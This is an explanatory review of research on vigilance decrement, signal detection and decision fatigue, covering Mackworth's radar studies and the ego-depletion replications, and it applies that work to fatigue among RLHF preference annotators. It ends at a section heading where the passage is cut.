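# Vigilance decrement and decision fatigue in prolonged human judgment work

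## How a decline in judgment over a session is defined and measured

In prolonged judgment work, a person assesses one item after another for hours, usually by the same rules. Radiologists, airport screeners, exam markers and judges with a full list of hearings all do this. Psychologists have studied whether such people get worse as they go on since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines. More recently, AI developers have paid preference annotators to do similar work, judging which of two or more AI answers is best.

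One such annotator might spend the day comparing pairs of answers to users' questions, shown side by side. In the set-up of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), she would rate each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", with room for a note on her reasons. If she picks the longer answer more often at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning, she may be tired. The afternoon's questions may also need longer answers, or she may have learned something about the task since the morning.

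Each of the annotator's choices is a preference label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how developers usually train on such labels. They first tune a language model on selected examples, then use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from where it began. Because the reward model replaces the annotator in this last stage, whatever it learned from the labels she gave at four o'clock also affects the language model's training.

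Errors that push labels in one direction matter more than random errors, which average out over a large dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that strain on annotators could produce directional errors. Testing this is difficult because the available preference datasets typically contain the question, the answers and the label, often with a timestamp, but seldom the annotator's time on task, breaks or workload.

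### Five things that go by the name of fatigue

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue as one reason preference labels vary, along with culture, expertise and interface design. "Fatigue" can refer to at least five different things.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's detection of targets as they spend longer on a monitoring or search task. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) uses "vigilance" only for watching for rare but critical events, and separates it from arousal (the body's general wakefulness) and alertness (a general readiness to respond). A screener looking for a knife is doing vigilance work by that definition. Preference annotation mostly falls outside it because annotators must respond to every pair, though looking for one false sentence in a long, fluent answer is closer to vigilance work.

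Decision fatigue is the proposed tendency to choose easier or default options after a long run of decisions. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, describe it as a gradual shift toward less effortful choices. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, object that researchers seldom specify in advance which choice counts as easier, so they can explain almost any pattern afterwards. For their own study of nurses at a Swedish telephone advice line, they made two predictions in advance: a tired nurse would fall back on her own most common urgency rating, and ratings overall would rise, because a high rating is safer. The definition also leaves open which option is easiest for an annotator comparing two answers. It could be "about the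 same", the longer answer, or the one on the left.

The daily body clock and lost sleep are separate influences that act together. *Time-on-task decrement in vigilance is modulated by inter-individual vulnerability* describes the standard model, in which one process builds pressure to sleep for as long as a person stays awake, and another, on a cycle of nearly 24 hours, promotes waking or sleep at particular times. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews 40 years of human experiments and finds that some results support the model's predictions and others contradict them, so the model is best treated as a good first approximation.

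Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of time on task, sleep loss and time of day. Marando, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day*, kept 21 people awake for 62 hours and had them drive a dull simulated highway for 30 minutes every eight hours. They averaged 46.7 crashes in the 9 a.m. drive on the third day and 18.2 in the 5 p.m. drive, despite eight more hours without sleep. Time on task had a separate effect, with drivers straying further from the centre of their lane in the second 15 minutes of a drive than in the first. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* reports that milder sleep loss, accumulated over a week, combined with long mental work to increase lapses of attention, while the ability to hold back a wrong response stayed largely intact.

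Strain that builds up over months is also different from a decline within a session. The World Health Organization, in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), describes burn-out as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and does not classify it as a medical condition. An annotator with burn-out may judge badly from the first item of the day, and comparing her mornings with her afternoons would then miss the problem.

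### Why work records tangle time, items and the hour

Time on task means time worked, or items judged, since the last break. It differs from the hour of the day, but the two are hard to separate in ordinary records. If an annotator always starts at nine, works without a break and spends four minutes on each item, then at eleven she has always worked two hours and judged thirty items. No statistical method can determine from her record alone whether the hour, the time worked or the number of items judged affects her judgment.

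Variation in starting times helps researchers separate the effect of time worked from that of time of day. Variation in pace is less useful than it seems for separating time worked from the number of items judged, because annotators often decide how long to spend on each item and when to pause. They may slow down because they are tired or because the items are hard. People who feel worn out may also stop early, which leaves the late items to those who tire least. A session is a run of judgments with no pause longer than a stated length, so a researcher who allows pauses of an hour will find longer sessions in the same log than one who allows ten minutes.

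The items being judged also change over the day. Andersson and colleagues abandoned time-of-day comparisons because different kinds of patients call at different hours. Instead, they compared nurses during the overlap between morning and afternoon shifts, when some were near the end of a shift and others had just begun. Incoming calls went to the nurses essentially at random, so the two groups differed in hours worked but not in clock time or case mix, which is a cleaner comparison than most annotation datasets would allow.

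Longer projects have the same problem. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement among the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The students labelled the first three batches in ordinary teaching weeks but had tests and deadlines during later ones, so the drop could reflect the accumulated labelling, the outside pressure, or both.

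Practice improves performance, which can hide the effects of fatigue. Steinborn, Flehmig and colleagues (2010), in *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests*, gave 100 people about 50 minutes of self-paced mental sums, twice, a week apart. In the first session, the average response time fell from 1,399 milliseconds in the first quarter to 1,195 in the last, and errors stayed at about 2.4%. In the second session, after most of the learning had taken place, people sped up much less, and their error rate rose from 1.4% to 1.9%. Response times grew more uneven in both sessions, with more very slow answers toward the end, although the first session's averages alone would suggest only improvement. Warming up can also hide a decline. If people do poorly on the first few items after a break, using those items as the baseline makes a later decline look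 smaller than it is.

Practice can also look like a decline. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label manipulation techniques in dialogues, with the same 30 texts at the start and again at the end. Average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, which could be mistaken for carelessness, but the second set of labels was, if anything, better. The experts among the annotators wrote down more intentions and consequences, and language models given the later labels as examples did slightly better on the remaining texts. The annotators rated the work as more demanding the second time, even though their labels had not become worse.

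### Signal detection: one fall in hits, two causes

When each item has a known right answer, signal detection theory is the standard way to describe a judge's performance. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. Each item produces some evidence in the judge's mind. Targets produce more on average than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap. The judge says yes whenever the evidence passes a cutoff.

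Two quantities describe the judge. Discriminability, written d′, measures how well the judge separates targets from non-targets, regardless of readiness to say yes. It is the distance between the average evidence from each, in units of the spread that both share. The criterion is the position of the cutoff, which is how much evidence the judge demands before saying yes. An observer sees the hit rate (the share of targets called targets) and the false-alarm rate (the share of non-targets called targets).

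In this example, non-targets average 0 and targets average 2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. A cutoff at 1.0 is one standard deviation below the target average and one above the non-target average. The first row of the table follows from these values, and the other rows show two ways a session might go.

| Judge | d′ | Cutoff | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
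| At the start | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, more cautious | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Later, less able to tell | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |

Hits fall by the same 15 points in both cases, so only the false alarms distinguish the two judges. The cautious judge sees as well as before but wants more evidence, which a change of instructions or incentives might correct. The other judge has lost some ability to see the difference. To calculate d′ from real data, a researcher converts the hit and false-alarm rates to distances on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. The cautious judge's rates of 69% and 7% give 0.5 minus −1.5, or 2.0, while the other judge's rates of 69% and 16% give 0.5 minus −1.0, or 1.5.

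Skinner and Giesbrecht write that a loss of discriminability raises false alarms, but false alarms do not rise in the table because the cutoff there stays a fixed distance from the non-target average. If a judge instead kept the cutoff halfway between the target and non-target averages, at 0.75, they would score 77% hits and 23% false alarms.

The method works only when there are enough false alarms to measure a change. A judge who wrongly flags one non-target in 200 will often produce none in an hour, so the count cannot fall further if the judge grows more cautious. Many classic vigilance experiments have this weakness, which is one reason psychologists still disagree about what causes the decrement.

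### Measures for work without a right answer

When an annotator compares two answers, discriminability would be how reliably they can tell which is better, and the criterion would be their bias toward a particular response, such as choosing the left-hand answer or calling a tie. Computing either measure requires knowing which answer was better. Often nobody knows, so researchers use substitutes.

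The usual measure is agreement with experts or with other annotators. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained annotators scored every answer, and the researchers compared a random 210 examples with the scores of a more expert team. Accuracy averaged 91%, which suggests the annotators understood the guidelines but is little evidence of whether their judgment declined over a day. If the 210 checks were spread evenly over eight hours, there would be about 26 an hour. At 91% accuracy, each hourly figure would have a standard error of between five and six percentage points, so a real drop of five points could easily go undetected.

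Agreement with the majority has a more serious flaw, because it can hold steady while the labels get worse if everyone drifts the same way. It can also be high for reasons unrelated to care. Abdulmumin and colleagues found agreement of 0.98 on tweets that all three students had labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. The software hid the students' labels from each other, but students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may have been in the same room, and timestamps cannot rule out that they talked.

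Self-consistency is how often a judge gives the same answer when shown the same item again, and it can be measured without an outside standard. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people repeat four language-labelling tasks after two weeks. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% agreement between different people. The items had been chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people's preferences after three days, and they favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight.

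These numbers are not as bad as they sound. Someone who chooses between two options, favors one 80% of the time, and decides afresh on each occasion will give the same answer on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Judgments can therefore be quite inconsistent before anyone gets tired, and a study of fatigue has to find a change beyond that baseline.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compared self-consistency with expert checks as ways of monitoring preference annotators and found self-consistency better over a wide range of conditions, especially where preferences split nearly evenly. In those cases, an expert's disagreement doesn't show that the annotator was careless. But consistent judgments can still be poor. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and so, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points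 out, is one who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. Self-consistency can also fall because an annotator has improved. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator re-rated images after six months and agreed only moderately with the earlier ratings, which the researchers attributed to a sharper eye for errors.

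Memory also complicates measurement, because an item repeated within the hour tests recall as much as judgment. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the gap between repeats grew. A study could reduce this problem by planting items from weeks earlier both early and late in a session, then comparing how often the annotator matches her old answers in each position. Existing data rarely allow this comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person seldom rates the same item twice in the widely used preference datasets. Among the repeats they did find, one annotator had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

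The spread of labels can be measured without repeated items. A researcher can count how often an annotator uses the middle of the scale, or how long the runs of identical labels are. Among the Setswana annotators, the average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and Abdulmumin and colleagues took this as a sign that two of the three were labelling on autopilot. But the mix of items can also lengthen runs, so run length has to be adjusted for it. Labels drawn at random in the proportions of the finished dataset would give runs averaging about 1.6, and a batch in which 60% of tweets were neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would give about 1.85 without any labelling on autopilot. Run length also fails to detect an annotator who has stopped reading but varies her labels.

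Time per item is the easiest measure to collect, since most platforms log it, but the hardest to interpret. The Setswana annotators went from about 20 seconds a tweet to under nine, but their speed was unrelated to their agreement. In logs of office typing, *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* found that speed held fairly steady through the morning while corrections rose, so timing alone would not have shown the morning's decline. Both measures got worse in the afternoon. Andersson and colleagues did not predict whether calls would get longer or shorter, because a tired nurse might ask fewer questions and finish sooner, or need longer to take in each answer.

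## Laboratory watch-keeping experiments since Mackworth's clock

Mackworth began studying radar operators in 1943, at the request of the Royal Air Force, to help determine how long their shifts should last. On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, the operators watched a screen for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts that they missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were trained and had an obvious reason to try.

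Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory using a kind of clock. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one a second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and observers had to report the skip. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. The gaps between skips ranged from 45 seconds to ten minutes, so the two figures would both be right if the skips came in the first 20 minutes of each half hour and a ten-minute gap followed. At 12 skips per half hour, about one movement in 150 was a target.

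In the longest version, observers watched for two hours without a break. Their detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more gradually. With 12 skips per half hour, the early drop amounts to roughly one extra miss every half hour, though Shalev calls it drastic. Some laboratories found larger losses. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares curves from three of them, all with about 30 targets an hour. One falls from near 85% to near 75%, and the other two fall from around 70% to a little above 50%.

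Mackworth also tried ways of preventing the decline. Observers who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered fully. Waiting for a telephone call lowered a second group's performance, but they improved sharply after the caller urged them, an hour in, to try harder. Giving a third group a second display made no difference, though it showed an aircraft that would enter a supposed danger zone, where they were warned to expect more signals. The telephone call both interrupted the task and encouraged effort, but *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

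In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the decline in detection was small for stationary signals and essentially over within about 35 minutes. He found larger declines for moving signals and attributed them to tired eyes. None of the studies met his original criteria, but he used them because he would otherwise have had almost no data. Most gave people a short practice with targets far more frequent than in the real test, and few established how well people detected the signal before the watch began.

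Averages also hide large differences between people. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, cites an experiment in which 20 to 50 percent of one group showed no decline. Detection scores on visual tasks were stable over four weeks, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.91, so some people may be much better at watching than others.

### What makes the decrement larger or smaller

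The event rate, or the number of things an observer must inspect per minute, strongly affects how well people detect targets. When events come faster, people miss more targets and their performance declines more steeply over time. Part of this could be because adding non-targets makes each event less likely to be a target. But the effect remains when experimenters also add targets to keep the proportion constant. Unpredictable timing also hurts performance, probably because people can no longer rest between events.

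People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. These target rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. When targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also made more false alarms. Both hits and false alarms tended to fall over the session. People's ability to distinguish targets from other rows (d′) held steady, while their criterion for reporting a target rose, more so when targets were rare.

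Results for complicated displays conflict. Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once and saw detection fall from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources over several hours and found little or no decline, but their observers missed many signals throughout, so their detection rate may have had less room to fall. Extended practice can help prevent a decline. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable.

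Much of the later research concerns the role of memory. In a successive task, the judge compares each item with a remembered standard, for example to decide whether a light is dimmer than usual. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is in view, as when the judge decides whether the left light is dimmer than the right. For an annotator, choosing between two answers side by side is closer to a simultaneous task, and scoring a single answer against remembered guidelines is closer to a successive one.

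Raja Parasuraman sorted earlier experiments by this distinction and found that d′ fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, and not in all of those. In 1979 he tested the pattern with sounds. His simultaneous task used bursts of noise, some containing a tone, and his successive task used tones, some slightly louder than the rest. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, and about one in 15 was a target at either rate. People rated their confidence on every sound, which gave Parasuraman hit and false-alarm rates at several cutoffs for each person, and so a firmer estimate of d′.

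Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that observers became more cautious, but d′ fell only in the fast successive condition. In a second experiment, with pairs of flashing lights, hits fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only when both lights dimmed together and observers had to remember the usual brightness.

*The vigilance decrement* questions whether memory is what matters. The brain responds less to a repeated event, and a louder tone closely resembles all the tones before it. Repetition may dull the response less when the signal is a tone inside noise, because the tone is quite different from plain noise.

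### The 1995 meta-analysis

See and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions, to find out how often sensitivity falls during a watch. For each condition, they took the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last and divided it by the square root of the error term in the experiment's test of time on task. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

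The 0.73 is likely to be larger than an ordinary standardised difference would be. When the same people are measured repeatedly, that error term mostly reflects how unevenly they change and leaves out how much they differ in overall ability. The figure also cannot be converted directly into missed targets.

The type of task made a large difference. See and colleagues separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from what they called cognitive tasks, which used letters, digits or other symbols. As the event rate rose from five to sixty a minute, the predicted loss grew from near zero to about 1.0 for successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 for simultaneous cognitive tasks. For simultaneous sensory tasks and successive cognitive tasks, faster events went with slightly smaller losses. An annotator who spends four minutes on each pair judges one-quarter of an event per minute, one-twentieth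 of the slowest rate in these predictions.

See and colleagues concluded that a true loss of discriminability was much more common than psychologists had believed. By contrast, Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, found in 1977 that observers consistently became stricter but that d′ seldom fell. When it did fall, the drop was about 20%. If the d′ of the judge in the earlier table fell by that much, from 2.0 to 1.6, and the cutoff stayed at 1.0, hits would fall from 84% to 73%, about as much as they did for Mackworth's observers.

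### Seeing less, demanding more or looking away

The disagreement goes back to 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers became more cautious while their d′ held steady, although hits did not decline in that experiment. That year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand and found that d′ fell. Jane Mackworth later found that d′ for brighter flashes fell when the background events came quickly but not when they came slowly, which explains some of the conflict.

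A third possibility, raised by Jerison and Pickett in 1963, is that people stop attending for a while. This distorts the standard analysis because an inattentive observer produces neither hits nor false alarms. Suppose the judge who began with 84% hits and 16% false alarms looks away a fifth of the time and is otherwise unchanged. The rates fall to 67% and 13%. A researcher who assumed constant attention would wrongly conclude that d′ had fallen from 2.0 to 1.6 and that the cutoff had risen from 1.0 to 1.1.

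Very low false-alarm rates cause a different error. A judge with a d′ of 4.0 might move the cutoff from 3.0 to 3.5, which lowers the hit rate from 84% to 69%. With 200 non-targets in each period, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly add half a false alarm, which makes the rate about 0.25% in both periods. The estimate of d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.3, although the judge has only become more cautious.

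Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this problem undermines much of the recent evidence for falling d′. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, words for other animals, which were as rare as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall across all the words. When they compared only targets and lures, where people made enough false alarms to measure, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not fall. Luna and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a large online and laboratory data set, where sensitivity appeared to fall only among people whose false alarms were near zero from the start.

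Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to the theory and methods behind this argument, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson's group overlooked large parts of the literature. The group's criticism applies best to short, easy modern tasks. It applies less well to Parasuraman's study, in which listeners rated their confidence on every sound, making the estimate of d′ much less dependent on a handful of false alarms.

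McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated three causes of the vigilance decrement by varying the strength of the signal. More caution means people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lost discriminability makes the change from "no" to "yes" more gradual as the signal strengthens. Lapses cause people to miss even obvious signals. The study found evidence of all three, but later studies with the same method, reviewed in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, found robust evidence only for caution and lapses.

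Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest a task that would give more usable data. People watch a stream of images, most of which last 800 milliseconds, and respond to the one in ten that lasts 1,120. Detection drops within about three minutes, so researchers could produce the decline several times in one sitting. Existing versions yield few false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht propose to increase them through instructions, rewards or more frequent targets. Jerison had already objected to this kind of change in the 1970s, arguing that a task altered to produce false alarms may no longer be the kind of watch that researchers set out to explain.

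The evidence is strongest that observers grow more cautious during a watch, since experiments on both sides of the argument show it. Lapses also seem real. Discriminability probably falls in fast tasks that rely on memory, but by an uncertain amount. Lapses and scarce false alarms may account for some of See and colleagues' figure of 0.73, and *The vigilance decrement* calls for a new analysis with methods that avoid those errors.

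### Why people decline

The oldest explanation still in wide use is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it, leaving less and less for each event. People do find these tasks hard. They generally rate the mental workload higher than that of mental arithmetic, and in one 40-minute watch self-reported fatigue rose by 120%.

The boredom account instead assumes that the task demands too little. On this account, people's minds wander because little holds their attention, and they miss signals.

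In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, Thomson and colleagues reviewed the evidence, found neither account sufficient, and combined parts of both. In their theory, the total attentional resource stays constant, but the mind tends to wander unless people actively keep it on the task. That control weakens over time, so mind-wandering takes up a growing share of the resource.

Kurzban and colleagues (2013) instead attribute the effort of paying attention to the other things a person's mind could be doing. Someone watching a pointer gives those up and gains little in return. As the watch continues, the alternatives become more attractive, until daydreaming seems a better use of time.

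Expectations alone could explain the growing caution. If people overestimate how common targets are, they report targets too often at first and less often as they learn the true rate. Craig (1978) found strong support for this pattern across 30 published studies. The practice sessions that Teichner criticised would encourage this overestimate because their targets were unusually frequent.

The explanations make different predictions, although their supporters have not always stated them precisely.

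| Explanation | Breaks | Pay | Harder work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Rest helps more than a similar task | Helps little, or briefly | Steeper decline |
| Boredom | A change of task helps as much as rest | Helps if people care more | Gentler decline if the work is absorbing |
| Failing control | Help if control recovers | Helps if people can regain control | Steeper decline, with less resource to spare |
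| Cost of other activities | Help if they satisfy the competing wish | Helps while the reward is worth the effort | Steeper decline unless rewards rise too |
| Learned expectations | Little effect | Changes the criterion | No clear prediction |

Most of these accounts predict that breaks will help, so showing that a break helps does little to distinguish between them. Comparing what people do during the break is more informative. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared complete rest with a different watching task and with continuing the original task. Complete rest worked best, which fits depletion better than boredom. Mackworth's telephone call is harder to explain by depletion, because a short message would hardly restore depleted resources.

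Evidence on task difficulty mostly favours explanations based on depletion or failing control. See and colleagues found that more demanding tasks had lower sensitivity and larger declines. Adams's many-source displays are an exception. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, after which performance worsened and the decline returned.

*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) tested the link with mind wandering more directly. For ten minutes, 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3. Fifteen times during the task, they rated their attention from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Accuracy, measured by an index that combines hits and false alarms, fell by about 7% from the first third of the task to the last, while mind wandering rose by 26%. Students whose accuracy fell most tended to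 report the largest rise in mind wandering, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

The 26% rise was from about 1.4 to 1.8 on a five-point scale, so the average student still reported being mostly on task at the end. The correlation also does not establish cause. Wandering thoughts may cause errors, but people may also lose interest when they notice their errors, and fatigue could cause both. The task also differs from Mackworth's clock because people press almost constantly and usually err by failing to stop in time.

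The same study offers only indirect evidence about pay and difficulty. Students who said they were more motivated or interested showed a smaller rise in mind wandering, and their response times became uneven more slowly, but their accuracy declined just as much as other students'. Those who found the task harder also reported a smaller rise in mind wandering, as the boredom account predicts. However, the students gave these ratings after the task, when they already knew how it had gone, and the experimenters did not vary their reward.

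In 1962 Frankmann and Adams complained that theories of vigilance were too loosely stated to test, and the complaint still applies. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion the most popular account of the decrement, but "qualitative and vague" at best. To be testable, a depletion theory would have to specify how quickly a given task uses up the resource and how quickly rest restores it. Without those rates, the theory can explain a quick recovery and a slow one equally well. *The vigilance decrement* holds, as Broadbent already did in 1971, that no single theory will cover everything and that several of these processes often operate together.

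### From the laboratory to working life

Laboratory watches avoid several of the problems that make work records hard to interpret, because the experimenter knows where every target is, decides when each one appears, and can randomly assign people to rest or continue. The decrement is therefore well established as an effect of continuous watching, but these experiments don't establish its size in any particular job.

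Laboratory experiments might exaggerate the decline because volunteers lose nothing by missing a double jump. High stakes do not eliminate it, though, since it also appeared in the operators over the Bay of Biscay, who were hunting submarines that sank Allied ships. In a more realistic experiment from 1989, soldiers stood in a foxhole for three hours and watched for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They became slower to detect the silhouettes, and the researchers suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

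Most participants in these studies had only brief practice, while a working inspector may have judged thousands of items. Training did not protect the radar operators from the vigilance decrement, but Fisk and Schneider's results suggest that practice could help when the target always looks the same, which is not the case for an annotator looking for false statements.

Pacing may matter most. The clock's pointer keeps moving when an observer's attention slips, so an observer who misses a skip can't go back and check. Broadbent argued in 1953 that people who control their own pace can make up for a lapse because the item is still there when they look back, and he expected them to show little or no decline. Kappauf and Powe tested this in 1959 by having people search booklets for particular numbers, at their own speed, for 75 minutes without a break. Detection stayed high but fell by a small,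 statistically significant amount.

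## Laboratory experiments on repeated choice and self-control

The theory behind decision fatigue grew partly out of research on watch-keeping. Early in his career, the psychologist Roy Baumeister spent about a year reading studies of self-control. He recounts in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that he noticed people seemed to lose self-control as they used it. Navy sonar operators could not keep their attention on the screen indefinitely, even when a missed submarine might kill them. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. He suspected that self-control runs on some kind of energy.

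In 1998, Baumeister and his students published their first experiments on the idea that using self-control drains it, and they called the drained state ego depletion. By self-control they meant overriding an impulse or habit. In *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, Baumeister, Vohs and Tice (2007) compare it to a muscle that tires with use and argue that using it on one task weakens it for unrelated ones. In most tests of the theory, experimenters randomly assign people to a first task that does or does not demand self-control, then give everyone the same second task. If the group given the demanding task does worse on the second one, the experimenters attribute the difference to depletion.

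### The choice experiments of 2008

Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues (2008), in *Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control*, proposed that making choices drains the same store as self-control. In one experiment, 40 psychology students received a packet of material about a course they were taking. Some made 35 choices between two options, such as which of two film clips to watch or which style of test question to have. The experimenter told them, truthfully, that their instructor would use the answers to plan the course. The other students read the same packet carefully but made no choices.

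Everyone then crossed the hall to a second experimenter, who did not know which group they were in and presented the next task as a separate study. The students had to trace two complex figures without lifting the pencil or going over any line twice, which was impossible for both figures. They could use as much paper as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Those who had made choices gave up after 9.11 minutes on average, and the others after 12.25 minutes.

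That is a large gap, about 0.85 of a standard deviation. Psychologists write this standardised difference between groups as d, which is different from the d′ of a single judge.

Giving up early on an impossible puzzle could also be good judgment, so Vohs and colleagues repeated the experiment with solvable multiplication problems. They also gave both groups exactly 12 minutes with the course material. Again, students who had made choices stopped sooner, after 14.7 minutes compared with 17.8, and made more errors per problem attempted.

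Another experiment tried to separate choosing from thinking about a choice. People who picked the components of a computer on Dell's website then worked at anagrams for 379 seconds, compared with 514 seconds for those who had only weighed the options and 571 for those who had clicked on someone else's selections. The difference was inconclusive at first, so the researchers ran 12 more people, randomly assigning them to choose or only weigh the options. Adding participants only when a result falls short of significance raises the risk of a false positive.

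These experiments measured how long people persisted at another task after making choices. They did not test whether the thirty-fifth choice was hastier than the first, or closer to a default, which is the relevant question for a preference annotator, who does nothing but choose. Vohs still drew a strong conclusion from them. In Pacific Standard's *Being a Decider Takes Its Toll*, she says that even choosing between white socks and black socks "taxes the self", which would mean that annotators are strained early in a shift.

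### What the large replications found

In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 83 studies of ego depletion and found an average effect size of d = 0.62. If that estimate were right, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about two times in three.

The 2008 studies had between 24 and 100 participants each, and small studies can inflate an average effect size. With 20 people in each group, d must reach about 0.64 for the difference to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be high even when the true effect is tiny. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes two later analyses that tried to account for unpublished results. One found no effect meaningfully different from zero, and the other found an effect only on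 standardised test scores.

Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, then ran a new test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people, using methods fixed in advance. In the demanding condition, people pressed a button to indicate whether each word contained an "e" that was not next to another vowel. The effect size on their next task was 0.04. Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2018), in *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, reanalysed data on more than 2,000 people from a project called Many Labs 3 and also found no effect on persistence at anagrams, a measure much like the one in the Dell experiment.

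Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, replied that Hagger's letter task had not depleted anyone. In the usual version, people first cross out every "e" on a page, which builds a habit they must resist when the rule changes. Hagger's team left out that stage, and their participants found the task frustrating but not tiring. Dang (2016) objected on similar grounds in a commentary on the replication. Baumeister had approved the task beforehand, but he and Vohs said they had never used it and that the project's rules excluded the tasks he preferred. They accepted that the burden of proof was now on them and promised a larger test.

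Five years later, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reported results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Specialists in ego depletion had proposed the tasks. Twenty laboratories used the crossing-out task with the habit stage restored, followed by tracing puzzles like those of 2008. At the other sixteen, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half had to avoid any word containing "a" or "n". Everyone then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

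The overall effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The researchers excluded 30% of participants from that analysis under rules they had set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny. An effect of that size means a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen undepleted one about 52 times in 100.

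On the tracing puzzles, depleted people gave up 27 seconds sooner, after about 16 and a half minutes. The gap in the 2008 study was more than three minutes. The later study stopped everyone at 20 minutes, which may have hidden some of the difference.

The writing task results are harder for defenders of the depletion theory to explain. In 2016, Baumeister and Vohs had singled out this task as properly depleting because English speakers have spent years writing with every letter. People who had to avoid "a" and "n" rated the task as far more difficult and effortful than the others did (d = 3.09), but the effect on their later performance was 0.01. For the crossing-out task, the ratings differed by only 0.46, but the effect on performance was 0.12 (not statistically significant). If effort drains a limited store of self-control, the writing task should have had the larger effect on performance,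 although the follow-up tests also differed.

These projects undermine the theory behind the 2008 choice experiments, but they did not repeat those experiments, because none used repeated choice as the first task.

### Whether the tasks were too short

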